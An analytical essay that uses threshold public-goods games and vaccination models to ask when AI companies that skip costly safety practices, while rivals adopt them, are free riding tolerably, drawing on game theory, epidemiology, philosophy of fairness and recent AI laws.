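# Vaccination Games, Threshold Public Goods and AI Safety: When Is Free Riding Tolerable?

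## Public goods, thresholds and what "tolerable" means

A public good is a benefit that reaches people whether or not they contributed to it, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Clean air and street lighting are standard examples. Because people benefit either way, each has a reason to let others contribute, and if enough people do so, the good falls short or never appears. Some public goods, however, need only a fixed number of contributors. Vaccination seems to be one, because once enough people are immune, an infection dies out and the few who skipped the vaccine are safe too. Researchers in AI governance have begun to describe the safety of AI systems as a public good, which raises the question of whether it also needs only a fixed number of contributors.

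Suppose three of the five companies developing advanced AI systems have adopted a safety practice that takes money and time, such as testing every model for dangerous abilities before release. The other two skip it and save the money and time. May they continue? Some people might say that three companies are enough, or that three are enough today but will not keep it up. Others might say that three companies protect nobody if a model from one of the other two can do the damage, or that the two are taking advantage of the three whatever the effect on safety. These answers differ partly over how the companies' individual precautions combine to make AI safer and partly over what would make skipping them acceptable.

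### The incentive to skip

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) use the usual definition of a public good as something that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one party can enjoy without reducing another's enjoyment. A stable climate meets both conditions, as does the eradication of a disease. They argue that markets may supply too little AI safety, because a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures and captures only part of the benefit.

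Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others provide without contributing to it, as a household does when it watches the town fireworks but gives nothing to the collection. Garrett Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three conditions that encourage it: what each member receives depends mainly on the others' contributions; contributing probably takes more from a member than it gives back; and one member's choice has little effect on what the others contribute. The third condition is doubtful for five companies that watch each other closely. Cullity also separates free riding from the failure to produce anything. If none of the five companies adopts the practice, they have a free rider problem but no free riders, because no company is providing a benefit for the others to enjoy.

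Group size affects whether people contribute to a public good, as David Hume explained in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, he wrote, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Such an agreement is impossible among a thousand neighbours because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. In modern terms, each of the two neighbours is pivotal, meaning that his choice decides whether the group has enough contributors.

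In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. For example, when everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right. Choices are strategic substitutes if each player's incentive to act falls as others act. Once one flatmate takes out the bins, the others have no reason to. Choices are strategic complements if the incentive rises as others act, as when a messaging app becomes more worth joining as one's friends join. A safety practice could be either. If a rival publishes test results that also apply to a company's own systems, the company has less reason to run the tests itself. If customers come to expect an outside audit because most suppliers have one, a company has more reason to pay for an audit.

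### Where the herd immunity threshold comes from

Epidemiologists use R0 to measure how easily an infection spreads. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the average number of people one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible. R0 depends on how people live and mix as well as on the germ.

The threshold follows in two steps. Suppose that a share v of the population is immune, that the immune people are a random selection, and that people mix at random. Each case would have infected R0 others, but a share v of those contacts now lead nowhere, so each case produces R0 × (1 − v) new ones. The infection shrinks when that number is below 1, and this happens once v exceeds

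1 − 1/R0.

The threshold is 50% when R0 = 2, 67% when R0 = 3 (roughly the figure that Vegvari and colleagues give for COVID-19) and 90% when R0 = 10. This leaves room for a share 1/R0 of the population to free ride by going without the vaccine. That share falls from half when R0 = 2 to a tenth for a much more contagious disease with R0 = 10.

Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, trace this result to papers from 1970 and 1975 and then list what it leaves out. Vaccines are imperfect, and if one cuts transmission by a fraction E, the required coverage rises to (1 − 1/R0)/E. For R0 = 4 and E = 0.8, that is about 94% instead of 75%. At E = 0.7 it exceeds 100%, so even vaccinating everybody would not stop the infection. Unvaccinated people also tend to cluster in families or religious communities that mix mostly with one another, and an outbreak can spread through such a group even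 when average national coverage looks high enough.

Differences in risk within a population can also make outbreaks easier to prevent. Fine and colleagues imagine a high-risk group, in which each case infects five others in the group, and a low-risk group, in which each case infects one. Vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group would be enough to prevent outbreaks, whatever the low-risk group did. The five developers also differ from one another, so which three have adopted the practice could matter more than how many have. Since nobody knows the true threshold in practice, Fine and colleagues advise vaccination managers to aim for 100% coverage and hope to exceed the threshold. Managers who follow this advice do not plan for a quota of free riders, even though the formula seems to allow one.

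### Four ways contributions can add up

Whether the two remaining developers are needed depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives to economists' usual assumption that efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets the smallest individual contribution. In Hirshleifer's classic example, recounted in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, islanders build dykes against flooding, and the lowest dyke determines everyone's protection. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets the largest individual contribution, as when several laboratories look for a cure and only one needs to succeed.

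The threshold rule comes from a game that Palfrey and Rosenthal published in 1984. Everyone gets the full benefit if at least a set number of members contribute, and nobody gets anything if fewer do. The table applies each rule to the five developers, on the simplifying assumption that a company adopts the practice either fully or not at all.

| Rule | Shared benefit | With three adopters out of five |
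|---|---|---|
| Sum | The total of all contributions | Three fifths of the full benefit; each further adopter adds a fifth |
| Threshold of three | Full if at least three contribute, otherwise nothing | The full benefit; further adopters add nothing |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Nothing until all five adopt |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | The full benefit; one adopter would have been enough |

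When the choice is yes or no, the last two rules are threshold rules with extreme thresholds. Best shot requires one contributor and weakest link requires all of them. Much of the disagreement about free riding on AI safety can therefore be stated as a disagreement about how many of the five must contribute.

There are mixed cases as well. In a correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight:

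X = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wIxI.

Here X is the shared benefit, x1 is the smallest contribution and xI is the largest. Setting every weight to 1 gives the sum rule, while a weight of 1 on the smallest contribution and 0 on the rest gives the weakest link. For goods between these two cases, smaller contributions count for more than larger ones, but the larger ones still count. Some kinds of AI safety may well be goods of this type.

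The rule also affects how much members gain by free riding. In his analysis, Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in a public good is milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) supported this with experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As the table shows, the weakest-link rule leaves no room for free riders. The group gets only what its weakest member gives, so a member who skips loses the benefit too and has the least to gain from free riding.

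### A provision threshold is not a tipping point

People use the word "threshold" for two things. A provision threshold is the number of contributors needed to provide the full shared benefit, beyond which more contributors add nothing. A tipping point is the number of adopters beyond which the remaining players also want to adopt. The two can have opposite effects on the remaining players. Suppose large customers start to insist on outside audits once three of the five companies have them. The fourth and fifth will then get audited too, even if their audits add nothing to public safety. If three audits provide the full benefit and no customer insists on them, the fourth and fifth have an incentive not to get audited.

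The threshold game shows both numbers in one model. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, restate it as follows. Each of n players decides, at the same time as the others, whether to contribute. Contributing costs c, which the player never gets back. If at least k players contribute, each of the n receives a benefit worth 1. A player who expects each of the others to contribute with probability p is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of them do, and the probability of that is

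C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n − 1, k − 1) counts the ways of choosing k − 1 contributors from the n − 1 others. Contributing is worth its cost only when this probability is at least c.

For five developers and a threshold of three, the expression becomes 6p²(1 − p)². If the practice costs a fifth of the benefit (c = 0.2), the probability of being pivotal equals the cost at p ≈ 0.24 and p ≈ 0.76. When developers expect each other to adopt with a probability below 0.24, each is too unlikely to be pivotal to justify the cost, and adoption falls to zero. Between 0.24 and 0.76, adopting is worth the cost, so adoption rises. Above 0.76, enough others will probably adopt anyway, so adoption falls back. The tipping point is therefore 0.24, or an average of 1.2 adopters out of five, while the provision threshold is three. Once past the tipping point, adoption settles at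 0.76 rather than 100%, and the group reaches its three adopters about 91% of the time.

That calculation assumes that each company chooses without knowing what the others will do. Nöldeke and Peña note that the game also has equilibria in which exactly k players contribute. The opening example, with three known adopters, is one of these. If any adopter dropped out, it would save 0.2 but lose the benefit of 1. If either of the other two companies adopted, it would lose 0.2 and gain nothing. A company benefits from adopting only when exactly two others adopt, so adoption is neither a pure substitute nor a pure complement.

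### Three senses of "tolerable"

Free riding might be tolerable in the sense that it is efficient, meaning that it doesn't reduce total welfare. In the threshold example, the five companies together receive 5 and the three adopters spend 0.6, which leaves 4.4. If all five adopted, the group would be left with 4, because the last two would spend 0.4 without adding any benefit. Under the sum rule, free riding is inefficient. Suppose each adoption costs 0.2 and brings 0.1 to each of the five companies. No company gains by adopting, but each one that doesn't adopt reduces the group's total by 0.3. Ntais and Talias (2026), in *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, give the general condition for vaccination, which is that free riding appears when the vaccine's cost to a person is more than its benefit to that person but less than its benefit to everybody. For AI, "everybody"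 has to include the public, which has far more at stake than five companies do.

Or it might be tolerable because it lasts, meaning that the adopters keep adopting. In the threshold game, three adopters are stable because each is pivotal, but four are not, because any one of them could drop out and lose nothing. Real adopters have other reasons to quit. Cullity describes a "sucker effect", in which people dislike having their contributions exploited and may stop contributing even when continuing would benefit them. A company or its shareholders may react the same way when two rivals save money at its expense.

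The third test is fairness, because free riding that harms no one may still be unfair. Cullity asks what is wrong with free riding when the free rider uses up nothing. The common answer is that free riders unfairly claim a privilege that they rely on others not to take. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own liberty in a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that a gang could then throw books into people's houses and demand payment. Hart's defenders answer with the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. The fence is worth far more to each villager than his share of the work, and it cannot protect only those who build it, so a villager who refuses to help does seem to act unfairly.

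The two developers in the example could use Nozick's argument, since they never asked the other three to test anything. How well it works for them depends on how closely the practice resembles the fence. The reason someone doesn't contribute also matters. Hardly anyone would accuse people who cannot safely take a vaccine of free riding, even though herd immunity protects them.

In the threshold example, two free riders out of five are tolerable on the first two tests but arguably not on the third. In vaccination, stability often fails because people have less reason to get vaccinated once a disease has become rare.

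### Four views of the five developers

One view is that free riding does no harm once a provision threshold is met, because the benefit is already complete. Another is that free riding keeps groups from reaching the threshold, as when self-interested choices leave vaccination short of herd immunity. A third treats AI safety as a weakest-link good, which leaves no room for free riding because every developer's practice counts. A fourth is that developers skip safety because competition rewards speed, and would do so even if they could not rely on anyone else's safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) models such a race, and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes a range of risk in which developers as a group would do better with safe development, but the pressures of the race push them all into unsafe development.

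These views come from literatures that have had little contact with one another. The provision rules come from economics, the herd immunity formula from epidemiology and the race models from work on AI. Ntais and Talias found that even within healthcare, studies of free riding tend to stay within one specialty, and that vaccination alone can resemble several different games depending on the disease and on what people believe. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017) joined two of the fields in *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games*, which treats vaccination as a threshold game. In a population of N, the required number of contributors is N(1 − 1/R0), rounded up. With N = 5 and R0 = 2 that number is three, the same as in the developers' example.

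Nobody appears to have published a vaccination game whose players are AI developers, so applying these games to AI relies on an analogy that can fail. Fine and colleagues point out that herd immunity comes entirely from a vaccine's effect on transmission. A vaccine that prevented illness but changed neither the risk of infection nor infectiousness would protect only those who took it. Similarly, a safety practice that improves only the adopter's own models would leave the public as exposed as before to the other two companies' models.

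## The view that free riding past a threshold does no harm

Suppose the safety practice does protect the public from all five companies' systems, and three adopters provide all the possible protection. The other two companies then seem to do no harm by skipping the practice. Many ordinary goods work this way. In an example from *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2015), a boss must nominate exactly two members of staff as trade union representatives. Once two people have volunteered, a third volunteer would add nothing, and the colleagues who didn't volunteer have harmed nobody.

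For AI companies, the closest match might be a search for flaws in software that all five build into their systems. Suppose three teams are enough to find every serious flaw, and they publish what they find. All five companies can then fix their systems. A fourth or fifth team would only spend money finding the same flaws again.

### A game in which exactly enough is best

The threshold game described earlier comes from *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984). In its general form, each of N players can contribute at a cost c, and all of them gain a larger benefit B if at least M contribute. The table shows every case for five developers, with a threshold of three, a benefit of 10 to each and a cost of 2.

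| Adopters | Each adopter gets | Each non-adopter gets | Total for the five | Who would gain by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | The adopter |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | Everyone |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 44 | Nobody |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 42 | Any adopter |
| 5 | 8 | – | 40 | Any adopter |

With three adopters, as before, nobody wants to switch, because an adopter would lose 10 to save 2 and a non-adopter would pay 2 for a benefit it already has. The same reasoning holds whenever B is larger than c, so "exactly M pay" is then a Nash equilibrium. It is also the best outcome for the group, whose total payoff is NB − Mc and falls by c with each further payer.

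The main argument for leaving the two companies alone is that forcing them to adopt would lower the total from 44 to 40 without making anyone safer. The arrangement also doesn't depend on goodwill, because each of the three adopters has a selfish reason to continue.

No company adopting is also an equilibrium. A company that adopts alone loses 2, because one adopter is two short of the threshold. If one adopter were enough, this would not be an equilibrium, because a company facing four non-adopters would get 8 by adopting and 0 by not adopting. With any threshold above one, a group can get stuck with no adopters even though every member would be better off at the threshold.

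A group that escapes the trap still has to settle which companies will adopt the practice. Five companies can form ten trios, and each trio is an equilibrium. Every company would rather be outside the trio, where it gets 10, than inside it, where it gets 8. Suppose that the companies announce their decisions one at a time and cannot take them back. The first two can refuse because enough companies remain to form a trio. Each of the last three then gets 8 if it adopts and 0 if it refuses, so all three adopt. The companies that rule out the practice earliest therefore gain the most, even though the arrangement is meant to promote safety.

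If the companies cannot observe one another and nothing marks three of them out, each may adopt with some probability p. The chance of being pivotal is again 6p²(1 − p)², so a company is indifferent between adopting and skipping when

60p²(1 − p)² = 2,

which holds at p ≈ 0.76 and p ≈ 0.24. These are the same figures as in the earlier example, because the cost is still a fifth of the benefit. At 0.76 the group reaches its three adopters about 91% of the time, and at 0.24 only about 9% of the time.

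Even the better of these equilibria shares the work badly. Four companies adopt in 40% of cases and all five in another 25%, while in 9% too few adopt and the money is wasted. If all five always adopted, they would end up with a total of 40. Leaving out two companies would raise that to 44 if everyone knew which two they were. When each company decides for itself whether to free ride, the total averages about 37.7, which is less than if none did.

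Palfrey and Rosenthal found that the random equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows. In a group of twenty that needs ten adopters, a player's chance of being pivotal is at most about 18%, whatever the others' probability of adopting. If adopting costs 20% of the benefit, it is therefore never worth it for a player who can only guess what the rest will do.

### Refunds and shared bills

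Part of the difficulty is the risk of paying for nothing, so Palfrey and Rosenthal also studied a version of the game in which payers get their money back if too few others pay. "Nobody pays" is still an equilibrium, because a lone payer gains nothing. But it is no longer strict, meaning that a player could leave it without losing anything. Dufwenberg and Patel explain that with refunds, every strict equilibrium has exactly the required number of payers.

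The refund also creates some new equilibria, but they are fragile because only indifference keeps the companies in them. With a threshold of three, for instance, a single adopter no longer has a reason to quit, since it will get its 2 back. The other four have no reason to join, since two adopters would still be too few.

The refund has a larger effect when the five companies choose at random. An adopter now pays only if at least two of the others adopt, so the cost side of the equation becomes 2 times the probability that they do. The equation then has a single solution between 0 and 1, at p ≈ 0.77. The group reaches its threshold 91% of the time, about as often as before, but the tipping point at 0.24 is gone. Adopting is the better choice whenever the others adopt with a probability between 0 and 0.77, so adoption can start from almost nothing. Bolle's summary of experiments on threshold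 games also reports that refunds make people more likely to contribute.

An AI company cannot get back six months spent on testing, but it can make a promise that binds it only once enough rivals have made the same promise. Some treaties work this way, taking effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. The company then gives up nothing until the threshold is within reach. Some AI companies' safety pledges do depend on what their rivals do, though a pledge that lets a company relax its precautions if rivals relax theirs does not commit it to start taking precautions once rivals do.

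Dufwenberg and Patel add a rule that when more players contribute than the good requires, the contributors split the cost, so four adopters would pay 1.5 each instead of 2. This changes little for purely selfish players, because a fourth adopter still pays 1.5 and gains nothing by it. But Dufwenberg and Patel are interested in players who also want to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Without cost-sharing, such players behave just as selfish ones do in the equilibria with exactly enough contributors. A bystander could not have made the contributors better off by joining them, so they have no reason to see its absence as unkind.

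That result suggests that the three companies that adopt the practice have no cause to resent the two that skip it, but it holds only if each adopter's cost is fixed. If the work can be divided, each company that stays out makes the others pay more, even when the public is just as safe. Three adopters would pay 2 each, while five would pay 1.2 each. Searching software for flaws can be divided this way, at least in part, and so can many other kinds of testing.

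Cost-sharing can also help determine who contributes. Dufwenberg and Patel describe a game with three players that needs two contributors. Two of the players care strongly about treating each other well, and the third is selfish. When the cost is shared, the only strict equilibrium is the one in which the first two contribute.

### When the threshold is uncertain

So far, the companies have known that three is enough. McBride (2003) extended Palfrey and Rosenthal's game to thresholds that players do not know exactly, and predicted that a little more uncertainty raises participation when the benefit is large and lowers it when the benefit is small.

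In the example of the five developers, suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be three or four. If three have adopted, a fourth raises the chance of success from one half to one. This is worth 5 to the fourth company, more than the cost of 2, so it adopts, and the number of free riders falls from two to one. Now suppose that the benefit to each company is 3 instead of 10. With a known threshold of three, three adopters would keep adopting, because each would lose 3 by quitting and save only 2. With the uncertain threshold, each adopter's contribution is worth only 1.5 to it, less than the cost of 2, so all of them quit. Not knowing the threshold therefore leads either more companies to adopt or all of them to quit, depending on the size of the benefit.

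Unreliable adopters cause a similar problem. Suppose that each company that adopts the practice has a 10% chance of carrying it out so badly that it doesn't count. Three adopters then succeed only if all three carry it out properly, which happens 73% of the time. A fourth adopter raises the chance of success to 95%, and a fifth raises it to 99%. Adoption costs each company 2. The fourth company would adopt, because it gains about 2.2 from doing so. The fifth would not, because it gains only about 0.4, even though its adoption is worth about 2.2 to the five companies together. Its free riding therefore does a little harm even without counting the benefit to the public, and much more if the public's stake is much larger than the companies'.

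A defender of the view can accept all of this and add a margin for error to the threshold. In a group of several hundred, that would still leave room for some free riders. With five companies and a threshold of three, a margin of one leaves room for only one free rider, and a margin of two leaves room for none.

### A threshold game for AI norms

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, applied a threshold game directly to AI. By then, organisations had published at least 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI. These principles are voluntary, and at least one study had found that ethical codes barely changed how technology professionals behaved. LaCroix and Mohseni asked when people would follow such principles, leaving aside what the principles should contain.

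The players are 100 AI researchers, sorted at random into groups of up to 20. A group might be a laboratory or a university department. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1, and following the norm uses up a fraction c of it. If enough of the group follow the norm, everyone keeps what they have left. If too few do, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment, so the expected loss is r × m. The payoffs are as follows.

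| | Enough of the group follow the norm | Too few follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the norm | 1 − c | 1 − rm − c |
| Ignores the norm | 1 | 1 − rm |

This has the same structure as Palfrey and Rosenthal's game, except that players try to avoid a loss rather than gain a benefit. If following the norm lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.5, the ratio is again one fifth. In a large population sorted into groups of five that each need three followers, the balance points would again be 24% and 76%.

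The researchers in the model do not work out their chances of being pivotal. They imitate. At each step the model picks two of them at random, and one may copy the other's choice, with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(5 × (own payoff − other's payoff))).

A researcher has a 50% chance of copying another who earns the same, and a 73% chance of copying one who earns 0.2 more. Some researchers also change their choice at random, which represents experimentation and error. The norm spreads when those who follow it do better on average than those who don't.

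Four patterns can result. In the first, the norm dies out from any starting point. In the second and third, the norm either dies out or settles into a stable mix of followers and free riders, depending on where the population starts. Under random changes, the population spends most of its time near the state where nobody follows the norm in the second pattern, and near the mix in the third. In the fourth, which occurs only in rare conditions, everyone ends up following the norm. The third pattern supports tolerance of free riders, because the norm survives for long periods while some people ignore it.

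Followers give up some of their payoff to follow the norm, so they always earn less than free riders in their own group. The norm can therefore spread only if followers are more often in groups that succeed, which depends heavily on group size. In a group of one, the researcher alone decides whether the group succeeds, so every follower succeeds. In a very large group, one person's choice makes almost no difference, so followers and free riders have the same chance of success and free riders come out ahead by the amount followers give up. That gap is smaller when followers give up less, and a higher expected loss increases the advantage of being in a successful group. LaCroix and Mohseni also found that cooperation is more likely when the norm needs a smaller share of followers.

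In the model, cooperation depends on the risk that people perceive. If researchers think a danger is smaller than it is, a norm that would benefit them all can fail. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, because failing to cooperate when it matters is worse than cooperating needlessly. That argument leaves out the possibility that people who discover the exaggeration will distrust the next warning.

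They recommend starting with small, separate groups and a few norms that are easy to follow, and they present their results as tentative hypotheses that need testing. Two of the model's assumptions limit how far this advice applies to companies building powerful systems.

In the model, a laboratory's safety depends only on whether it reaches its own threshold, even if every other laboratory ignores the norm. That is reasonable for norms whose benefits stay within the laboratory, such as documenting data carefully so that colleagues don't misuse it. But if one developer's system could harm people everywhere, dividing the developers into small groups would not protect one group from another's failure. All 100 researchers would in effect belong to one group, and if 50 of them had to follow the norm, nobody's chance of being pivotal could exceed about 8%.

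In the model, free riders also gain only by avoiding the cost of the norm. They don't finish sooner or take customers or investors from those who follow it. A company that skips months of testing might do all three, and the companies that test would then lose more than the cost of the tests. LaCroix and Mohseni's stable mix of followers and free riders might not last in such a market.

Even a stable mix of norm followers and free riders can leave some groups with too many free riders. With groups of five and 76% of the population following the norm, about 9% of groups would still fall short of the three followers they need.

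### Laws that excuse smaller developers

Several AI laws exempt smaller developers from some requirements, which might look like official permission to free ride. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The smaller ones must still publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

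New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to replace the spending test with a revenue line like California's. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bases its duties mainly on the model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Small companies that train one have these duties too, although the act calls for simpler ways for them to comply.

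None of these laws exempts companies according to how many others have adopted the practice, as a law based on the threshold game would. Once three companies had adopted it, such a law would exempt the fourth and fifth, however large they were, and if one of the three stopped, it would require one of the others to take its place. California exempts a company with revenue of $400 million from the framework requirement whether or not the large companies comply, and it never exempts a large company because enough others have published their frameworks.

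The exemptions make more sense as judgements about danger and cost. Models trained with less computing power will usually be less capable, and a legal team that a large company could easily afford could be a serious expense for a new one. California's legislature noted in the act that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation might then be necessary. The legislators would have had no reason to expect this if they had thought that the large companies' precautions already protected people from the small companies' models. Their approach is closer to vaccinating the group in which an infection spreads fastest, as in the two-group population that Fine and colleagues imagined, than to letting a fixed number of people opt out.

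Revenue is a rough guide to danger, since a company with rich investors and few customers can train a very capable model. But using it gives everyone a public rule about who may stay out. The threshold game has no such rule, and much of the moral objection to free riding concerns its absence.

### Who gets to stay out?

In the example, the three adopters get 8 each and the two free riders get 10. Nothing entitles the two to the extra 2, which they may get only because they refused first. *Moral Free Riding* (Cullity 1995) explains how this could be unfair even though it harms nobody. It begins with a passenger who rides without a ticket on a bus service where payment is on the honor system. The service runs no worse, but she depends on other people's willingness to pay while making an exception of herself.

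The two companies might answer that the passenger chose to board, whereas they never asked for anyone's protection. Cullity considers that answer through the case of a fisherman on a polluted lake. All the others agree to stop polluting and to help clean the water. He refuses, saying that he never asked for a cleaner lake and is only carrying on as before. Anyone who excuses him and condemns the passenger has to explain why boarding the bus makes the difference. Cullity argues that her intention to take the ride cannot explain it, because the passengers who pay have that intention too. A plan to ride free cannot explain it either, because a passenger who boards meaning to pay, and changes her mind on seeing no conductor, acts just as unfairly. The remaining explanation is that she refuses to contribute to something that is worth the contribution and exists only because others contribute,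 and the fisherman does the same.

The principle needs limits, or people could put others in debt simply by benefiting them. Cullity imagines elves who secretly repair a householder's shoes overnight and charge for it in the morning. He therefore holds that refusing to pay is unfair only if three conditions hold. First, the benefits of the scheme must be worth more to the person than the costs. Second, treating all similar demands as binding must not leave practically everyone worse off, as it would if anybody could charge for unrequested repairs. Third, the person must not be raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

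The first condition does not excuse the two companies, because the benefit of 10 exceeds the cost of 2. The second gives them some protection against abuse. If any three companies could choose an expensive practice and force their rivals to copy it, large companies might choose practices that smaller rivals could not afford. Software checks that protect everybody's products seem more like the lake example than the shoes example.

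Their best defence rests on the third condition. Cullity counts wastefulness among the legitimate objections to a scheme, and a scheme that makes all five companies adopt when three are enough wastes 4. But he adds that the refusal must itself be a way of raising the objection, and a company that quietly keeps the savings is not raising it.

The companies can also avoid the waste without the unfairness if three do the work and all five pay for it. The total cost is 6, or 1.2 each, so the two that stay out would each pay 1.2 and the three adopters would each receive 0.8. Every company then ends up with 8.8, more than the 8 it would get if all five adopted. Taking turns, with each company adopting in three years out of five, would have the same effect over time. Once either arrangement is on offer, a company that rejects it can no longer say that it only wants to avoid pointless work. Because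 three adopters are enough, the other two needn't adopt the practice, but that doesn't settle whether they should help pay for it.

Anyone who stays out can be asked what would happen if everyone did the same. The two companies can reply that not everyone does, and that they would step in if one of the three dropped out. Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, argues that moral theorists were wrong to turn this question into a test for every kind of action, but accepts that it is a fair objection to free riding. It may be fair partly because the companies' reply works only for those who make it first. If all five had said that they would step in if needed, none would have started.

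Philosophers have had the same argument about vaccination, where a population above its herd immunity threshold can also stay above it when some people don't contribute. *COVID-19 vaccine refusal as unfair free-riding* (Kelsall, 2024) discusses a passage in which the philosopher Angus Dawson describes herd immunity as something in which people have a "convergent interest", meaning that nobody can own a separate share of it. Dawson observes that herd immunity is especially open to free riding because it requires only a threshold level of immunity. *Vaccination ethics* divides the resulting duty into a duty not to free ride on herd immunity where it exists and a duty for people to do their part towards it whether or not their own vaccination makes a difference.

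When a threshold allows some people not to contribute, some have a better claim to that exemption than others. With an R0 of 10, a tenth of the population can go unvaccinated. If 6% are too young or too ill for the vaccine, only another 4% can skip it, and each person who refuses by choice reduces the margin that protects the 6%. Among AI developers, a university laboratory that could not continue its work if it had to pay for the full safety practice might have a similar claim, but two rich companies that merely refused first do not.

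Bradley and Navin's *Vaccine Refusal is Not Free Riding* argues that most people who refuse vaccines aren't free riders, because they think the vaccine is dangerous or useless and don't plan to rely on other people's immunity. A few do plan to. Verweij (2022), in *The (Un)fairness of Vaccination Freeriding*, cites the American vaccine critic Robert Sears, who advised parents not to share their fears with the neighbours, because measles would return if too many families avoided the vaccine. Kelsall replies to Bradley and Navin that motives don't matter, and Cullity's case of the fisherman supports him. Companies can't use Bradley and Navin's objection as easily as most parents can, since a company that follows its rivals' published test results knows whose work it is relying on.

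Verweij defends free riders on other grounds. He accepts that people who refuse vaccines usually do free ride, and that they may put nobody at risk where coverage is more than sufficient. Unfairness would then be the main argument for compelling them, as it is for making everyone pay taxes even when the government has a surplus, but he denies that they act unfairly. People get vaccinated to protect themselves and their children, and for most of them this protection alone is reason enough. Herd immunity is an added benefit that requires nothing more of them, so they have no burden to complain about. A dike is different because if only 90% of it is built, the builders are flooded along with everyone else.

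Kelsall thinks COVID-19 vaccination meets all of Cullity's conditions for unfair free riding. He points out that vaccination brought shared benefits besides herd immunity, including less pressure on hospitals and an earlier end to restrictions. Slowing an infection also helps people before a population reaches the herd immunity threshold. Those who refused the vaccine enjoyed these benefits too.

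Verweij accepts that his argument might not cover programmes that vaccinate one group to protect another, such as flu vaccination for schoolchildren to protect the elderly. Whether it excuses the two AI companies depends on why the other three adopted testing. If testing pays for itself through fewer faults and more loyal customers, they bear no net cost and have little to complain about. But if they test mainly to protect people who will never buy from them, they are more like the schoolchildren and can fairly ask their rivals to share the cost.

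## The view that free riding stops groups short of herd immunity

Verweij's defence of people who refuse vaccines assumes that everyone else has enough reason to get vaccinated for their own sake. But each person who gets vaccinated makes infection less likely for those who haven't, which gives them less reason to do the same. Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, argued that self-interest may prevent a population from ever eradicating a disease. Once enough people are immune, even a tiny risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk of infection, and the rest decline vaccination before the population reaches its herd immunity threshold. If safety practices for AI work the same way, the five companies may never reach the three adopters needed to make the other two harmless.

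### Where vaccination stops

Bauch and Earn's game concerns a childhood disease that circulates constantly and a vaccine that works perfectly. *The Vaccination Game on Networks* (Tjikundi and Broom, 2025) restates its payoffs. Vaccination brings a loss to the person, mainly the risk of a bad reaction, and infection usually brings a larger one. Let r be the loss from vaccination divided by the loss from infection, so that r = 0.01 if infection would be a hundred times worse. If one infection counts as a loss of 1, a vaccinated person loses r for certain, while an unvaccinated person loses 1 with probability π, the chance of catching the disease at some point in life.

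The value of π follows from the disease's long-run balance. When the number of cases is steady, each case infects one other person on average. It would infect R0 people if everybody were susceptible, so the susceptible share of the population must be 1/R0. Births equal deaths in the model and everybody faces the same death rate, so susceptible people also make up a share 1/R0 of all deaths. If parents vaccinate a share p of newborns, the other 1 − p start life susceptible. The fraction of these who die of something else without ever catching the disease is 1/R0 divided by 1 − p. The others catch it, so

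π = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)).

For R0 = 10, an unvaccinated person's risk is 90% if nobody else is vaccinated. It is still 80% when half the population is vaccinated and 50% when four fifths are. It then drops quickly, to 9% at 89% coverage and to zero at the 90% threshold.

A person does better to get vaccinated while π is above r, and better to refuse once π is below r. Coverage settles where the two are equal:

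p = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r)).

The herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/R0. If vaccination has any cost, 1 − r is less than 1 and coverage settles below the threshold. If r is as high as 1 − 1/R0, nobody gets vaccinated, because people would rather risk infection even when no one else is immune.

The gap can be small. With r = 0.1, coverage reaches 88.9% instead of 90% when R0 = 10, and 44.4% instead of 50% when R0 = 2. But the disease never goes away, because if it did, people would stop getting vaccinated and it could return.

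A person who gets vaccinated alone still gains protection, so vaccinations can start from zero, unlike contributions in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game. The vaccination game therefore has no tipping point, and each person's incentive to get vaccinated falls steadily as others do so.

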